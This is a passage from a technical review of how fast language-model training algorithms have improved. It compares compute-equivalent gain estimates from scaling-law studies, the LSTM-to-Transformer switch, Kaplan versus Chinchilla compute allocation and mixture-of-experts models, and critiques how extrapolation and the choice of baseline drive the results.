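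The direction of the bias in the real data is unclear. If the companies with the best methods also have the largest datasets, as seems natural, true progress would be faster than estimated. But Whitfill found a hint of the opposite. Experiments with a fixed method, such as those of Hoffmann and colleagues, give a β of about 0.37, while the 2024 study's β is 0.040. The rate of progress is the yearly term divided by β, so if the study's β is nine times too low, its estimate of progress is nine times too high, and the true growth rate of effective data would be about 10% a year instead of 90%. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, because the two results could differ for many other reasons.

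Selection is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Training datasets have grown about 2.5-fold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). If β were 0.37 in a formula without a floor, that growth alone would have reduced the data term of the loss by 29% a year. The constants of the 2024 study imply a fall of only about 7% from more data and better use of it combined, so methods would have had to get worse to account for the difference. The two exponents probably describe different things, since 0.37 applies only to loss above a floor and 0.040 to a formula without one. However, Ho and colleagues found similar exponents when they added a floor, although they could hardly determine its value from their data. They suspected instead that most of their models lie in a range of compute where the competing scaling curves have similar slopes.

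Anson Ho, the first author of both studies, replied in Epoch AI's newsletter in 2026. He accepted that the assumption of equal methods is false and called the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". He still thinks the compute needed falls several-fold a year, because studies using different approaches all suggest it. Whitfill's argument weakens this defence because it applies to nearly every estimate based on published models. The later method of measuring k within one family at a time is less vulnerable to the criticism, because a developer uses nearly the same methods for the small and large models in a family. However, few families have enough published results for this method.

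Whitfill suggests running experiments that vary compute or methods at random. The alternative is to find an event that changed how much compute developers used without affecting their methods. For example, a sudden chip shortage might work if it hit some developers and not others.

### Separating the developers

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, deal with part of this problem by estimating each major developer's advantage separately. They used 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and measured performance on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test. Their formula is

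$$\ln\frac{y}{1-y} = \beta_0 + \beta_c \log C + \delta_t + \nu_j + \varepsilon$$

where y is the score as a fraction. The term δ depends on the release period and stands for progress that all developers share, ν depends on the developer, and ε covers whatever is peculiar to a single model. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, which keeps predicted scores between 0 and 100%.

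Ten times the compute raises this quantity by 0.79. Shared progress raised it by about 0.69 between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the last, which began in July 2024. That is equivalent to 7.5 times the compute. The midpoints of the two periods are about 20 months apart, so the compute-equivalent gain is roughly 3.5 times per year. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, the total gain was 11 times, or about 4.4 times per year.

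Developers differed widely in how efficiently they used compute, which a formula based only on dates can't account for. Compared with small developers, DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute and Microsoft about 60 times as much. Even after allowing for the developer and the period, a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. Mertens and colleagues count good data, fine-tuning and larger teacher models among a developer's possible advantages, so these ratios don't measure better algorithms alone.

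A fixed term for each developer accounts for a constant advantage but not one that changes over the two and a half years. If a developer improved its methods faster than its competitors while also increasing its compute, the fit could still attribute some of the gain from better methods to compute.

They also conclude that compute explains 80 to 90% of the performance of the best models. Their data start with Llama 2 70B as the best model of the first period and end with GPT-4.5, which they estimate used nearly 5,000 times as much compute. However, GPT-4 came out during the first period and was considerably better than Llama 2. Starting from GPT-4 would have made the increase in compute much smaller.

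### Progress in the length of tasks

METR introduced a quite different measure of performance, the time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do the software tasks that an AI agent completes half the time. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) combines METR's data with a simple model in which the horizon depends only on effective compute. Any growth in the horizon that growth in training compute can't explain must then come from better methods.

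To find out how much compute alone lengthens the horizon, they used two model families, Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They inferred Qwen's horizons from benchmark scores instead of testing the models on METR's tasks. When horizon was plotted against compute on logarithmic axes, the points lay close to a straight line, with a similar slope in both families. From the slope and their model, they estimated that methods improve by a factor of about 3.5 a year.

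The line flattened somewhat for the largest models. Whitfill and colleagues think this may be because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the larger models had fewer tokens per parameter. Converting each model's compute into the least compute that would reach the same loss improved the fit. The same problem affects any estimate of k from a model family trained on a single shared dataset, including the estimates in the Rosetta Stone paper.

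Their model also gives a reason why regressions struggle to separate compute from methods. They assume that researchers find better algorithms mainly by running experiments, which also use compute. If so, a developer that buys more chips gets larger training runs and better methods at around the same time.

### Current estimates

The table lists the main estimates as yearly gains, converting doubling times where necessary.

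| Source | Evidence | Yearly gain | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image classifiers | 2.5 | 1.4 to 10 (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss of language models, 2012 to 2023 | 2.7 | 1.8 to 6.3 (95%) |
| Mertens and colleagues | MMLU-Pro scores, 2022 to 2025 | about 3.5 | not given as a yearly rate |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizons, 2019 to 2025 | about 3.5 | 2 to 40 (95%) |
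| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 38 benchmarks, k from model families | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | The same scale, compute and date fitted together | 20 | 7 to 40 (95%) |
| Scher, 2025 | Record-holders and earlier research | 20 | 2 to 200 (80%) |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Anson Ho's best guess from the literature | 10 | 2 to 50 (80%) |

The interval for time horizons comes from Ho's list of estimates, which gives a central value of 3. The list also has a wider interval for the 2024 study, 1.5 to 64, which Ho recalculated with updated data. Whitfill had also found a bug in the original code, but according to Ho it hardly changed the results.

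Other publications from 2026 mostly reuse these figures. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives 3 to 60 times a year, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2 to 6, citing research from 2024. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools four estimates, including one based on the price of running openly available models that reach a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Adjusted for cheaper hardware, that price falls by a factor of 3.22 a year (90% interval 1.54 to 6.75). This agrees well with the lower training estimates, but it measures the cost of using a model, which developers can reduce by spending more compute on training.

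Agreement among the estimates is also weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Several use the same compute estimates and benchmark results, and most assume that progress is steady and equivalent to multiplying training compute by the same factor at every scale. If that assumption is wrong, the true value could lie outside an uncertainty interval that accounts only for the limited number of models.

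Ho's best guess of 10 a year is higher than most fitted estimates partly because it covers all training compute, including post-training, in which developers teach a model to reason and follow instructions. He describes it as a judgement that might change from day to day. He also finds its implications hard to believe. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a gain of 10 a year would make the newer model about a million times as efficient, compared with about 400 times at 2.7 a year. Yet both are Transformers, and their designs don't look that different. Ho suspects that much of the gain came from better data, and that a few older innovations became more valuable as training runs grew.

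## Improvements whose gain depends on scale

When an innovation makes the scaling curve steeper, its gain grows with compute, so a gain measured at one scale doesn't apply at another. In the curves Gundlach and colleagues fitted to the LSTM and the Transformer, the compute saving grows by a factor of 1.9 with every tenfold increase in compute.

Suppose a developer tests two changes at 10¹⁸ FLOP. The first has a gain of 1.2, which grows by 26% with each tenfold increase in compute. The second has a gain of 1.5, which shrinks by 11% with each tenfold increase. At 10²⁵ FLOP, the first has a gain of 6, while the second has a gain of 0.67, which is below 1 and therefore wastes compute. A developer who tested only small models would wrongly choose the second. Muon's advantage over AdamW may be a real example of a shrinking gain, though the evidence conflicts.

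### Tests at one or two sizes

Sanderson and colleagues divide improvements into compute-independent changes, which help about equally at every scale, and compute-dependent changes, which help large models but do little for small ones or even harm them. These categories match the scale-invariant and scale-dependent improvements defined earlier, except that their scheme doesn't include gains that shrink with scale.

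They tested the idea by training models of about 50 and 110 million parameters with nanoGPT, a simple open-source program for training models like GPT-2. Two of the five changes were expected to be compute-dependent. Multi-query attention lets parallel parts of the attention mechanism share stored data, and sparse attention compares each token with only some of the earlier ones. The other three changes were expected to be compute-independent.

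| Change | Expected type | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| The last three together | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

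Sanderson and colleagues take these results as support for their division. The compute-independent changes gave a combined gain of up to 3.5, while the compute-dependent ones hurt the smaller model but nearly matched the baseline in the larger one. However, the 3.5 comes from the smaller model, and the combined gain roughly halved when the model doubled in size, whereas a compute-independent gain should stay about the same.

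Estimating a slope requires tests at two or more sizes, and two sizes this close together give a poor estimate. Both models ran for 50,000 steps, so the larger one used only about 2.2 times the compute of the smaller. Extending a power law through the two points to ten times the larger model's compute gives a gain of 6 for sparse attention and 0.26 for the three compute-independent changes together. The second figure is almost certainly wrong, since developers use rotary encoding and some form of normalisation in far larger models.

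FlashAttention gives a rough estimate of the measurement noise. It doesn't change the model's output, so its gain should be 1, but the measured gain was 1.06, an error of 6%. An error of that size in one of the two gains would make a projection to ten million times the compute wrong by a factor of about 3.5.

Another weakness of the set-up is that the baseline apparently had no layer normalisation, which even the 2017 Transformer used, so a good part of the 3.5 comes from an old component. The runs also covered only a twelfth of the 600,000 steps that the full-size model needs to converge. The separate gains from the three changes multiply to 3.65 and 1.92 at the two sizes, slightly more than the combined gains, so the results don't support Sanderson and colleagues' suggestion that the changes reinforce one another.

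Sanderson and colleagues classify multi-query attention as compute-dependent partly because of its benefits after training. The technique saves memory when people use the finished model, and made one part of the model run 12 times faster. This matters more in large models. They estimate its compute-equivalent gain in training at about 1.

### From the LSTM to the Transformer

Gundlach and colleagues fitted whole scaling curves to Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million, all trained on C4, a public collection of web text. Every model got 40 tokens per parameter, twice the usual ratio, because a model that stops training early may never reach its compute-optimal point. For each design, they took the lowest loss reached at each amount of compute from 10¹⁶ FLOP upwards, subtracted the floor of 1.9, and fitted a power law.

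They tuned the learning rate separately for each design. They tried eight learning rates, each about 1.8 times the last, in short runs at 11 model sizes, then fitted a formula for the best rate as a function of size. The LSTM's other settings came mostly from a strong 2017 recipe.

The experimenters departed from that recipe by removing dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training so that it doesn't memorise a small dataset. With so much web text, memorisation was hardly a risk, and removing dropout lowered the loss of one LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. On the LSTM's fitted curve, that drop is equivalent to about eight times the compute. If they had kept dropout in the LSTM baseline, they would have credited much of that factor to the Transformer. They also tried LSTMs with two layers, which did worse than one layer at every size.

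The fits gave the exponents used earlier, 0.067 for the LSTM (95% interval ±0.001) and 0.093 for the Transformer. The LSTM needs 7.9 times the Transformer's compute to reach a loss of 5.3, 29 times to reach 4.4, and about 77 times at 2017 compute levels.

Only the first of these figures is close to the data, and individual training curves give 5.9 for it instead of 7.9. According to the fitted curve, an LSTM would need about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to reach a loss of 4.4, eight times as much as the largest LSTM used. The factor of 77 corresponds to an LSTM trained with roughly 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 500 times as much as the largest one used.

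Sanderson and colleagues estimated the Transformer's gain at 20 to 50 by comparing the operations reported for translation systems in 2017. A small Transformer trained with 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP did at least as well as a rival trained with 7.7 × 10¹⁹, a ratio of 23. A large one trained with 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP did about as well as a group of models that had used 1.2 × 10²¹, a ratio of 52. But the models in that group were not LSTMs, and combining several models takes a lot of compute for a small gain in accuracy. A 2024 study of published models by Ho and colleagues gave a best estimate of only 7.2 for the Transformer's gain.

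The models' small size is a reason to doubt the slopes. Each language model needs a table with one row for each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary. In the largest LSTM, this table holds 19.3 million of the 20.5 million parameters, leaving about 1.2 million for the LSTM itself. In the largest Transformer, the table holds 12.9 million of the 29 million parameters. The rest of the network therefore grows at a different rate in the two designs, which could explain some of the difference in slope.

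The short texts could bias the comparison in either direction. During training, error signals reached back through at most 32 tokens of the LSTM's input, which probably hurt its performance. But the passages were only 128 tokens long, so the Transformer benefited little from its strength with long texts. Gundlach and colleagues concede that a more extensive search for settings might make LSTMs scale better, but they point out that an earlier study of speech models also found steeper scaling curves for Transformers.

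They found much smaller differences among Transformers. The "Retro" version, which reverses four later changes, has an exponent of 0.089, compared with 0.093 for the modern version. They treat the four changes as scale-invariant, which is reasonable within the range they tested. If taken literally, however, a difference of 0.004 would increase the compute saving by about 10% with every tenfold increase in compute, or 1.8-fold between 10¹⁷ and 10²³ FLOP. Testing the changes together could also miss two that alter the exponent in opposite directions.

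The optimizer also made little difference to the slope. Transformers trained with SGD and with AdamW had nearly parallel scaling curves. SGD was less stable, and its curve bent slightly at the start, so the evidence for a constant gain is weaker than in the comparison between the two Transformers.

### Dividing compute between parameters and data

A gain can also vary with scale when the network stays the same. An example is the correction of Kaplan's rule for dividing compute, which favoured larger models over more data. To calculate what the correction was worth, Gundlach and colleagues took the Chinchilla loss formula as the truth and entered the model sizes and token counts that Kaplan's rule recommends. The reducible losses under the two rules are

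$$L_{\text{Kaplan}} - E = \frac{28{,}738}{C^{0.248}} + \frac{20.3}{C^{0.076}}, \qquad L_{\text{Chinchilla}} - E \approx \frac{1{,}070}{C^{0.154}}$$

Under Kaplan's rule, the first term is the penalty for limited model size and the second is the penalty for limited data. With a small budget, the rule makes the model too small, so the first term dominates. That term falls faster than the Chinchilla curve as compute grows, so the gap between the rules narrows. With a large budget, the rule provides too little data, so the second term dominates. That term falls more slowly than the Chinchilla curve, so the gap widens again. No single exponent describes Kaplan's curve, so the gain is neither a constant nor a simple power of compute.

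The table follows from these formulas. The last column is the factor by which Chinchilla's division reduces the compute needed to match Kaplan's.

| Compute under Kaplan's rule, in FLOP | Tokens per parameter, Kaplan | Tokens per parameter, Chinchilla | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 560 | 16 | 2.6 |
| 10¹⁹ | 23 | 32 | 1.0 |
| 10²¹ | 2.8 | 50 | 1.8 |
| 10²² | 1.0 | 63 | 3.4 |
| 10²³ | 0.34 | 78 | 7.3 |

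(The Chinchilla column differs from the rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter because the published constants for parameters and data aren't quite equal.) Around 10¹⁹ FLOP, the two rules lead to nearly the same model, so a researcher who compared them only at that scale would conclude that the correction was worthless.

The calculation assumes that developers followed each rule exactly, but Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how many did. OpenAI didn't follow Kaplan's rule exactly for GPT-3. The rule would have meant about 510 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens for GPT-3's budget, and the gain from switching would have been 11. OpenAI used 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, for which the same formula gives a gain of about 3.

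Kaplan's rule was wrong because of how Kaplan and colleagues ran their small experiments and counted the compute. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues reproduced the error in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), then removed its causes one at a time. They did more than 900 training runs on models with 5 to 901 million parameters, using budgets from about 10¹⁶ to 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. At each step they measured the exponent that links the best model size to compute. An exponent of 0.5 means that parameters and data should grow at the same rate. Kaplan and colleagues had obtained 0.88 from their raw results and 0.73 after correcting for batch size.

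| Set-up, each including the corrections above it unless stated | Exponent for model size | Best tokens per parameter over the budgets tested |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's | 0.84 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Output layer counted | 0.71 | 9 to 232 |
| Shorter warm-up | 0.60 | 7 to 50 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.57 | 10 to 39 |
| Batch size and optimizer tuned for each model size, without the decay | 0.50 | 14 to 16 |

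The first correction is to count the operations in the output layer, which turns the network's result into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left these operations out. They make up about 10% of the arithmetic in the larger models but about 90% in the smallest, so the omission distorts the slope as well as the level.

The warm-up caused a similar distortion. Kaplan and colleagues raised the learning rate gradually over the first 3,000 steps, or 1.57 billion tokens, whatever the size of the model. For a small model, that is at least as long as the whole compute-optimal run, so small models had to train on more data than they should have needed just to get past the warm-up. Larger models were less affected, so the best amount of data seemed to grow slowly with model size. The batches, at about half a million tokens each, were also so large that small models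 got only a few hundred steps.

Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected that learning-rate decay, the gradual lowering of the rate during a run, affected the exponent. Porian and colleagues found that it had little effect, and their final set-up reaches an exponent of 0.50 without any decay.

Kaplan's way of counting parameters may even be enough to explain the adjusted figure of 0.73. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) reaches this conclusion mainly through mathematical analysis and simulation. It uses Chinchilla's loss formula to simulate 20 models ranging from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion, as in Kaplan's study, and leaves the vocabulary tables out of the count as Kaplan did. The best-fitting exponent is close to 0.73, even though parameters and data grow almost equally under Chinchilla's formula. Porian and colleagues give more weight to warm-up and tuning, but both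 explanations depend on errors that matter most in small models.

Such errors can also make a gain seem to depend on scale when it doesn't. Porian and colleagues found that the shorter warm-up and better optimizer settings lowered the loss considerably at small budgets but only slightly at large ones. If the uncorrected recipe had been the baseline for a new method, the method's gain would have seemed to shrink with scale because the baseline would have improved too quickly. A baseline whose settings suit small models better than large ones would make the gain seem to grow. The LSTM comparison searched only over learning rates, so it can't rule this out.

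### Mixture-of-experts models

In a standard (dense) Transformer, every token passes through all the parameters. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model replaces some of the large layers with many smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. The model can therefore have far more parameters than it uses for any one token. Its training compute depends on the parameters that each token passes through, called active parameters, so N in the 6ND formula counts only these.

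Gundlach and colleagues assign MoE a constant gain of 2. They didn't test it, because routing is hard to get right in very small models, and instead chose a cautious value from earlier comparisons, several of which found less than a twofold gain. They mention that the gains from newer ways of increasing the number of experts may depend on scale, but these methods fall outside the period they studied. Sanderson and colleagues give a range of 7 to 11. The 7 comes from comparing two models that did the same amount of arithmetic per token. The 11 is the ratio of chip hours between Llama 3.1-405B and DeepSeek-V3, which differ in many ways besides MoE.

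Two large sets of experiments found gains that grow with compute. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters. They first worked out the best learning rate, batch size and division of compute separately for dense and MoE models. Their measure, "efficiency leverage", is the compute-equivalent gain of an MoE model over a dense one. It increased as the model used a smaller share of its experts for each token. For a model that uses 3.1% of its experts per token, their fitted formula gives a gain of about 4.6 at 10²⁰ FLOP. Under the formula, the gain rises by about a quarter with every tenfold increase in compute, reaching just over 7 at 10²² FLOP.

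They then tested the prediction by training an MoE model with 0.85 billion active parameters and a dense model with 6.1 billion on the same trillion tokens, so the dense model used about seven times the compute. The final losses differed by about 0.01, and the MoE model averaged slightly higher on benchmarks, 45.5 against 44.0. This direct comparison is good evidence for a gain of around 7, since most estimates at this scale rely on extrapolation alone. But the gain isn't uniform across tasks. On BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, the MoE model scored 35.7 and the dense model scored 48.0.

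Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, reported much larger gains of 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP and more than 40 beyond 10²⁵ FLOP. They ran over 100 experiments, varying expert size, model size and the amount of data. Splitting each expert into smaller ones lets the router match tokens to experts more precisely, and they found that the best degree of splitting increases with the compute budget.

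| Source | Gain over a dense Transformer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2 at every scale | Cautious reading of earlier comparisons |
| Sanderson and colleagues | 7 to 11 | Published results for large models |
| Tian and colleagues | about 4.6 at 10²⁰ FLOP, 7 at 10²² | Fitted curves and one direct test |
| Krajewski and colleagues | 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP, over 40 beyond 10²⁵ | Fitted curves |

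The gain of 40 is extrapolated far beyond the experiments. Krajewski and colleagues trained models with at most 3.7 billion total parameters, of which about 86 million were active, on up to 130 billion tokens. That is less than 10²⁰ FLOP, so the projection spans more than five orders of magnitude. Combining their constants for parameters and data gives scaling exponents of 0.0645 for MoE and 0.0632 for dense models. These are so close that tiny errors in the fit would substantially change how fast the estimated gain grows. The paper's rounded constants reproduce the gain of about 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP, but beyond 10²⁵ FLOP they give a gain closer to 30 than 40.

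Even at 10²⁰ FLOP, the two studies' estimates of the gain differ by a factor of more than four. Tian and colleagues offer several reasons. Krajewski and colleagues activated one expert in 64 in their basic design, instead of one in 32, and a sparser model has a larger gain. But by Tian and colleagues' formula, this difference raises the gain by only about 20%. The two groups also define the size of an expert differently, but both let that size vary and report results near the best value.

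The remaining reason they give for the gap is tuning. Krajewski and colleagues used the same settings across their experiments, while Tian and colleagues adjusted theirs for each compute budget. If the fixed settings suited MoE models better than dense ones, the measured gain would be too large. This seems the most likely cause, but nobody has tested it by rerunning one study's models with the other's settings.

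How researchers set the amount of training data can even reverse the trend. In 2022, Clark and colleagues trained every model on 130 billion tokens and concluded that MoE's advantage shrinks as models grow, until dense models do better. Both later groups object that MoE models do best with fewer active parameters and more tokens, so a fixed dataset leaves the large ones undertrained. The objection is plausible, but under the formula from Krajewski and colleagues, MoE stays ahead at every size even with 130 billion tokens.

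Another difficulty is that the published formulas cover different variables. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) compares five earlier formulas, none of which includes all four of total parameters, active parameters, data and expert size. A constant gain is also possible in theory. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) derives conditions under which adding experts mainly changes the constants of the scaling curve and leaves its exponents unchanged.

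An MoE model also needs more memory than a dense model trained with the same compute. The MoE model that needed only a seventh of the compute to match a dense model has 17.5 billion parameters to store, almost three times as many as the dense model. A developer with many chips but little memory on each might still prefer the dense model.

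## How extrapolation and the choice of baseline set the result

Gains that grow with scale could explain why small experiments find modest improvements while studies of published models find much larger ones. Gundlach and colleagues tested this idea by trying to account for the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for the years up to 2023 with the combined effect of individual improvements.

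### Rebuilding the 22,000-fold gain

At small scale, the product of the individual gains is far below the total gain. A modern Transformer needs 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM to reach a loss of 5.3. Gundlach and colleagues took three further gains from the literature: a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, 1.68 for better ways of splitting text into tokens, and at most 3 for better training data. The four gains multiply to about 80, which leaves a factor of 275 unexplained.

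They then extended their scaling curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the level they use for 2023. The table gives each gain at that level and its share of the total logarithm.

| Change | Gain | Logarithm (base 10) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, with compute divided by Kaplan's rule | 352 | 2.55 | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 0.57 | 16% |
| All other changes | 2.6 | 0.41 | 12% |
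| Total | about 3,360 | 3.53 | 100% |

The 2.6 is roughly 2, the factor for mixture-of-experts, times 1.33, the factor measured for four later changes to the Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues left data and tokens out of this total because they thought those estimates were too uncertain.

The first two rows are the scale-dependent changes, and together they make up 88% of the logarithm of the total gain. The shares are based on logarithms because the gains multiply, so only their logarithms can be added. The other changes make up only 12%, but without them the total gain would fall from 3,360 to about 1,300.

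The 88% also overstates how much of the progress came from scaling up, because it includes the gain that the Transformer already has in small models. Without the later changes, a small Transformer has a gain of about 6 over the LSTM. By 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, this gain has grown by a factor of 220, to about 1,300. That growth accounts for about two thirds of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

The reconstruction still falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5, but a few defensible choices would raise it above that figure. Including the estimates for tokens and data would multiply the total by 5. Using the mixture-of-experts gain of 7 that Tian and colleagues found at this scale, instead of 2, would multiply it by 3.5. A higher compute level would also raise the total. The level used here, 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, is a point on a trend line through notable models, and GPT-3 had used 24 times as much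 in 2020. At GPT-3's level, the Transformer's gain on the fitted curves is about three times as large. Together, the three choices would raise the total to well over 100,000.

Agreement within a factor of 6.5 is therefore weak confirmation of either study, especially since the 22,000 figure is uncertain by several orders of magnitude.

Different figures for the reconstruction are also in circulation. The first version of the study, from November 2025, gave a total of 6,930 for 2023 because it put the step from the LSTM to the Transformer at 725 instead of 352. It also gave 21,400 for 2025, at 2 × 10²³ FLOP, which is close to 22,000 but covers two more years of growth in compute. Forethought still used 21,400 in August 2026, and a summary by MIT FutureTech, the group behind the study, gives the scale-dependent share as 91%. The conference abstract by Gundlach and colleagues also has the old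 total of 6,930.

The revision, which added larger LSTMs, changed the estimates furthest from the data the most. The Transformer's gain rose from 26 to 29 at a loss of 4.4 and fell from 91 to 77 at 2017 compute levels. At the 2023 compute level, the estimate for the first step in the table halved.

### How far the curves are extended

The largest Transformer in these experiments used about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so reaching the 2023 level means extending the Transformer curve by almost five orders of magnitude. The LSTM curve must extend even further, since an LSTM would need more than 10²⁵ FLOP to match the 2023 Transformer, over eight orders of magnitude beyond the largest LSTM in the study. Anson Ho objects in Epoch AI's newsletter that the relationship between gain and scale might itself change at larger scales.

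Even if both curves stay straight, the result depends heavily on the gap between their exponents (0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM). Gundlach and colleagues recalculated the gain with this gap 25% smaller and 25% larger.

| Gap between the exponents | Gain if anchored at 10¹⁶ FLOP | Gain if not anchored |
|---|---|---|
| 25% smaller | 485 | 17 |
| 25% larger | 35,860 | 2.16 million |

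With the published constants and an unchanged gap, the formula for g gives about 3,600 for a Transformer without mixture-of-experts. The same formula comes close to all four figures in the table if the LSTM's exponent takes the whole change, moving to 0.0735 or 0.0605. (The corresponding part of the reconstruction is about 1,700, and rounding in the constants could explain the difference.)

Anchoring means choosing the point on the curve that stays fixed when the exponent changes. If the coefficient stays the same, that point is at one FLOP, sixteen orders of magnitude below the data. Lowering the LSTM's exponent to 0.0605 in this way raises its reducible loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP from 3.4 to 4.3, which contradicts the training runs. Anchoring at 10¹⁶ FLOP keeps the measured value there and changes the curve only at larger scales.

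The anchored range is therefore the fairer test, and its upper end is still 74 times its lower end.

The statistical fit alone gives a much smaller uncertainty. The 95% interval for the LSTM's exponent is ±0.001, which allows an anchored gain of between about 2,600 and 5,000. But this interval reflects only how closely the measured points fit a line, so it doesn't cover errors that tilt the whole line or a bend that appears only at larger scales.

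A small error is enough to tilt the line that much. Raising the LSTM's exponent to 0.0735 lowers its predicted loss at 10¹⁷ FLOP, which is within the range tested, by only 0.04. If poor settings had raised the loss of the largest LSTMs by that amount and left the smallest unaffected, the points could still lie close to a line, but the extrapolated gain would be 3,600 when the true gain was about 500. Changing one setting, dropout, had already lowered the loss of a small LSTM by 0.6.

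The Transformer's exponent has some outside support. Porian and colleagues used the same tokenization and slightly different data, and found exponents of 0.092 to 0.106. The top of that range would widen the gap between the two designs by half, so a change of 25% is not an extreme test. Gundlach and colleagues found very little earlier scaling work to compare with their LSTM result.

### The same models, different rates of progress

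The measured rate of progress depends on the reference algorithm, even without new algorithms. Suppose a company adopts a modern mixture-of-experts Transformer and never changes it, but increases its training compute by a factor of 4.1 every year, the trend for notable models. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the gain of its models over LSTMs grows by 63% a year. The gain over dense Transformers stays at 2, so the rate of progress measured against them is 0%.

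The first rate comes from the difference in slope. To match each year's 4.1-fold increase in the company's compute, an LSTM needs a larger increase, so the ratio between the two budgets widens. If compute grows by a factor of r each year, the four-step gain grows each year by a factor of

$$r^{\,\alpha_1/\alpha_0-1}$$

where α₀ is the exponent of the reference algorithm and α₁ that of the newer one. With the LSTM as the reference, this gives 59% a year for the early Transformer's exponent of 0.089 and 73% for the modern one's 0.093, on either side of the published 63%. If compute merely doubled every year, the early Transformer's gain would grow by 26% a year. If compute stopped growing, r would be 1 and the rate would be zero for any pair of exponents.

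Applying the 4.1-fold growth in compute to the earlier figures for Kaplan's and Chinchilla's rules gives two more rates for the same unchanging company.

| Reference algorithm | Apparent progress per year |
|---|---|
| LSTM | 63% |
| Transformer under Kaplan's rule, 10¹⁹ to 10²¹ FLOP | about 20% |
| Transformer under Kaplan's rule, 10²² to 10²³ FLOP | about 60% |
| Dense Transformer under Chinchilla's rule | 0% |

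The zero in the last row holds only if mixture-of-experts has the same gain at every scale. If its gain rises by about a quarter with every tenfold increase in compute, as Tian and colleagues found, the company's apparent progress over dense Transformers is about 14% a year.

Byrnes (2026) describes the same effect in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, using an example in which the Transformer never changes but its advantage over the LSTM grows tenfold between the scales of 2018 and 2025. Byrnes equates this to 50% a year, but a tenfold gain over seven years is about 39% a year.

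A yearly rate measured this way therefore holds only while compute keeps growing as it did in the period studied. Forethought shows the difference using the first version's figures. With compute growing as it did from 2017 to 2025, the gain is 21,400 and the doubling time is about 7 months. With compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the gain is 155 and the doubling time is about 13 months.

Almost all of the 155 comes from switching once from the LSTM to the Transformer. The other changes in the reconstruction have a combined gain of 2.6, or about 13% a year over the eight years. (In the first version of their paper, Gundlach and colleagues put the total at 10¹⁸ FLOP at only 20 and concluded that algorithms had improved less than hardware. The constants from the revised version give about 180, so that comparison with hardware is doubtful.)

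The annual rate also depends on the choice of years. The first version spread its gain of 6,930 over the eleven years from 2012 to 2023, which gives a factor of 2.23 a year. Spreading the revised total of 3,360 over the same period gives 2.1. But the changes in the reconstruction begin with the Transformer in 2017, and spreading the revised total over the six years from 2017 to 2023 gives 3.9.

### Time or compute as the driver

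Gundlach and colleagues suggest that much of the measured progress may have come from growing compute, more than from a steady flow of inventions. Past trends can't show whether this is right, because compute increased over time for most of the period. Better evidence comes from cases where training compute stayed about the same.

Ho pointed to one such case in Epoch AI's newsletter in early 2026. Models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. If most progress came from scaling up the Transformer, progress should have slowed down. He thinks better data more likely explains the recent gains, though he accepts that scale-dependent improvements were also important.

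The comparison between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b, which took about the same amount of compute to train, supports the same conclusion. Both are Transformers, so none of the gain comes from the switch from the LSTM. Correcting how GPT-3 divided its compute between model size and training data gives a factor of about 3, mixture-of-experts a factor of 2 to 7, and the later changes to the Transformer a factor of about 1.3. Multiplying these gives a gain of 8 to 27 times over the five years. Epoch AI's estimate from MMLU scores was 30 to 3,000 times, so even at its lower end, some of the gain would have to come from data, reasoning and other changes.

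Another reply is that the reconstruction covers too few innovations. Byrnes lists several that it omits, including methods that let a model handle texts much longer than the 128-token passages in the experiments. Byrnes finds it puzzling that the first version came so close to the full 22,000 without them, and suspects errors elsewhere made up the difference.

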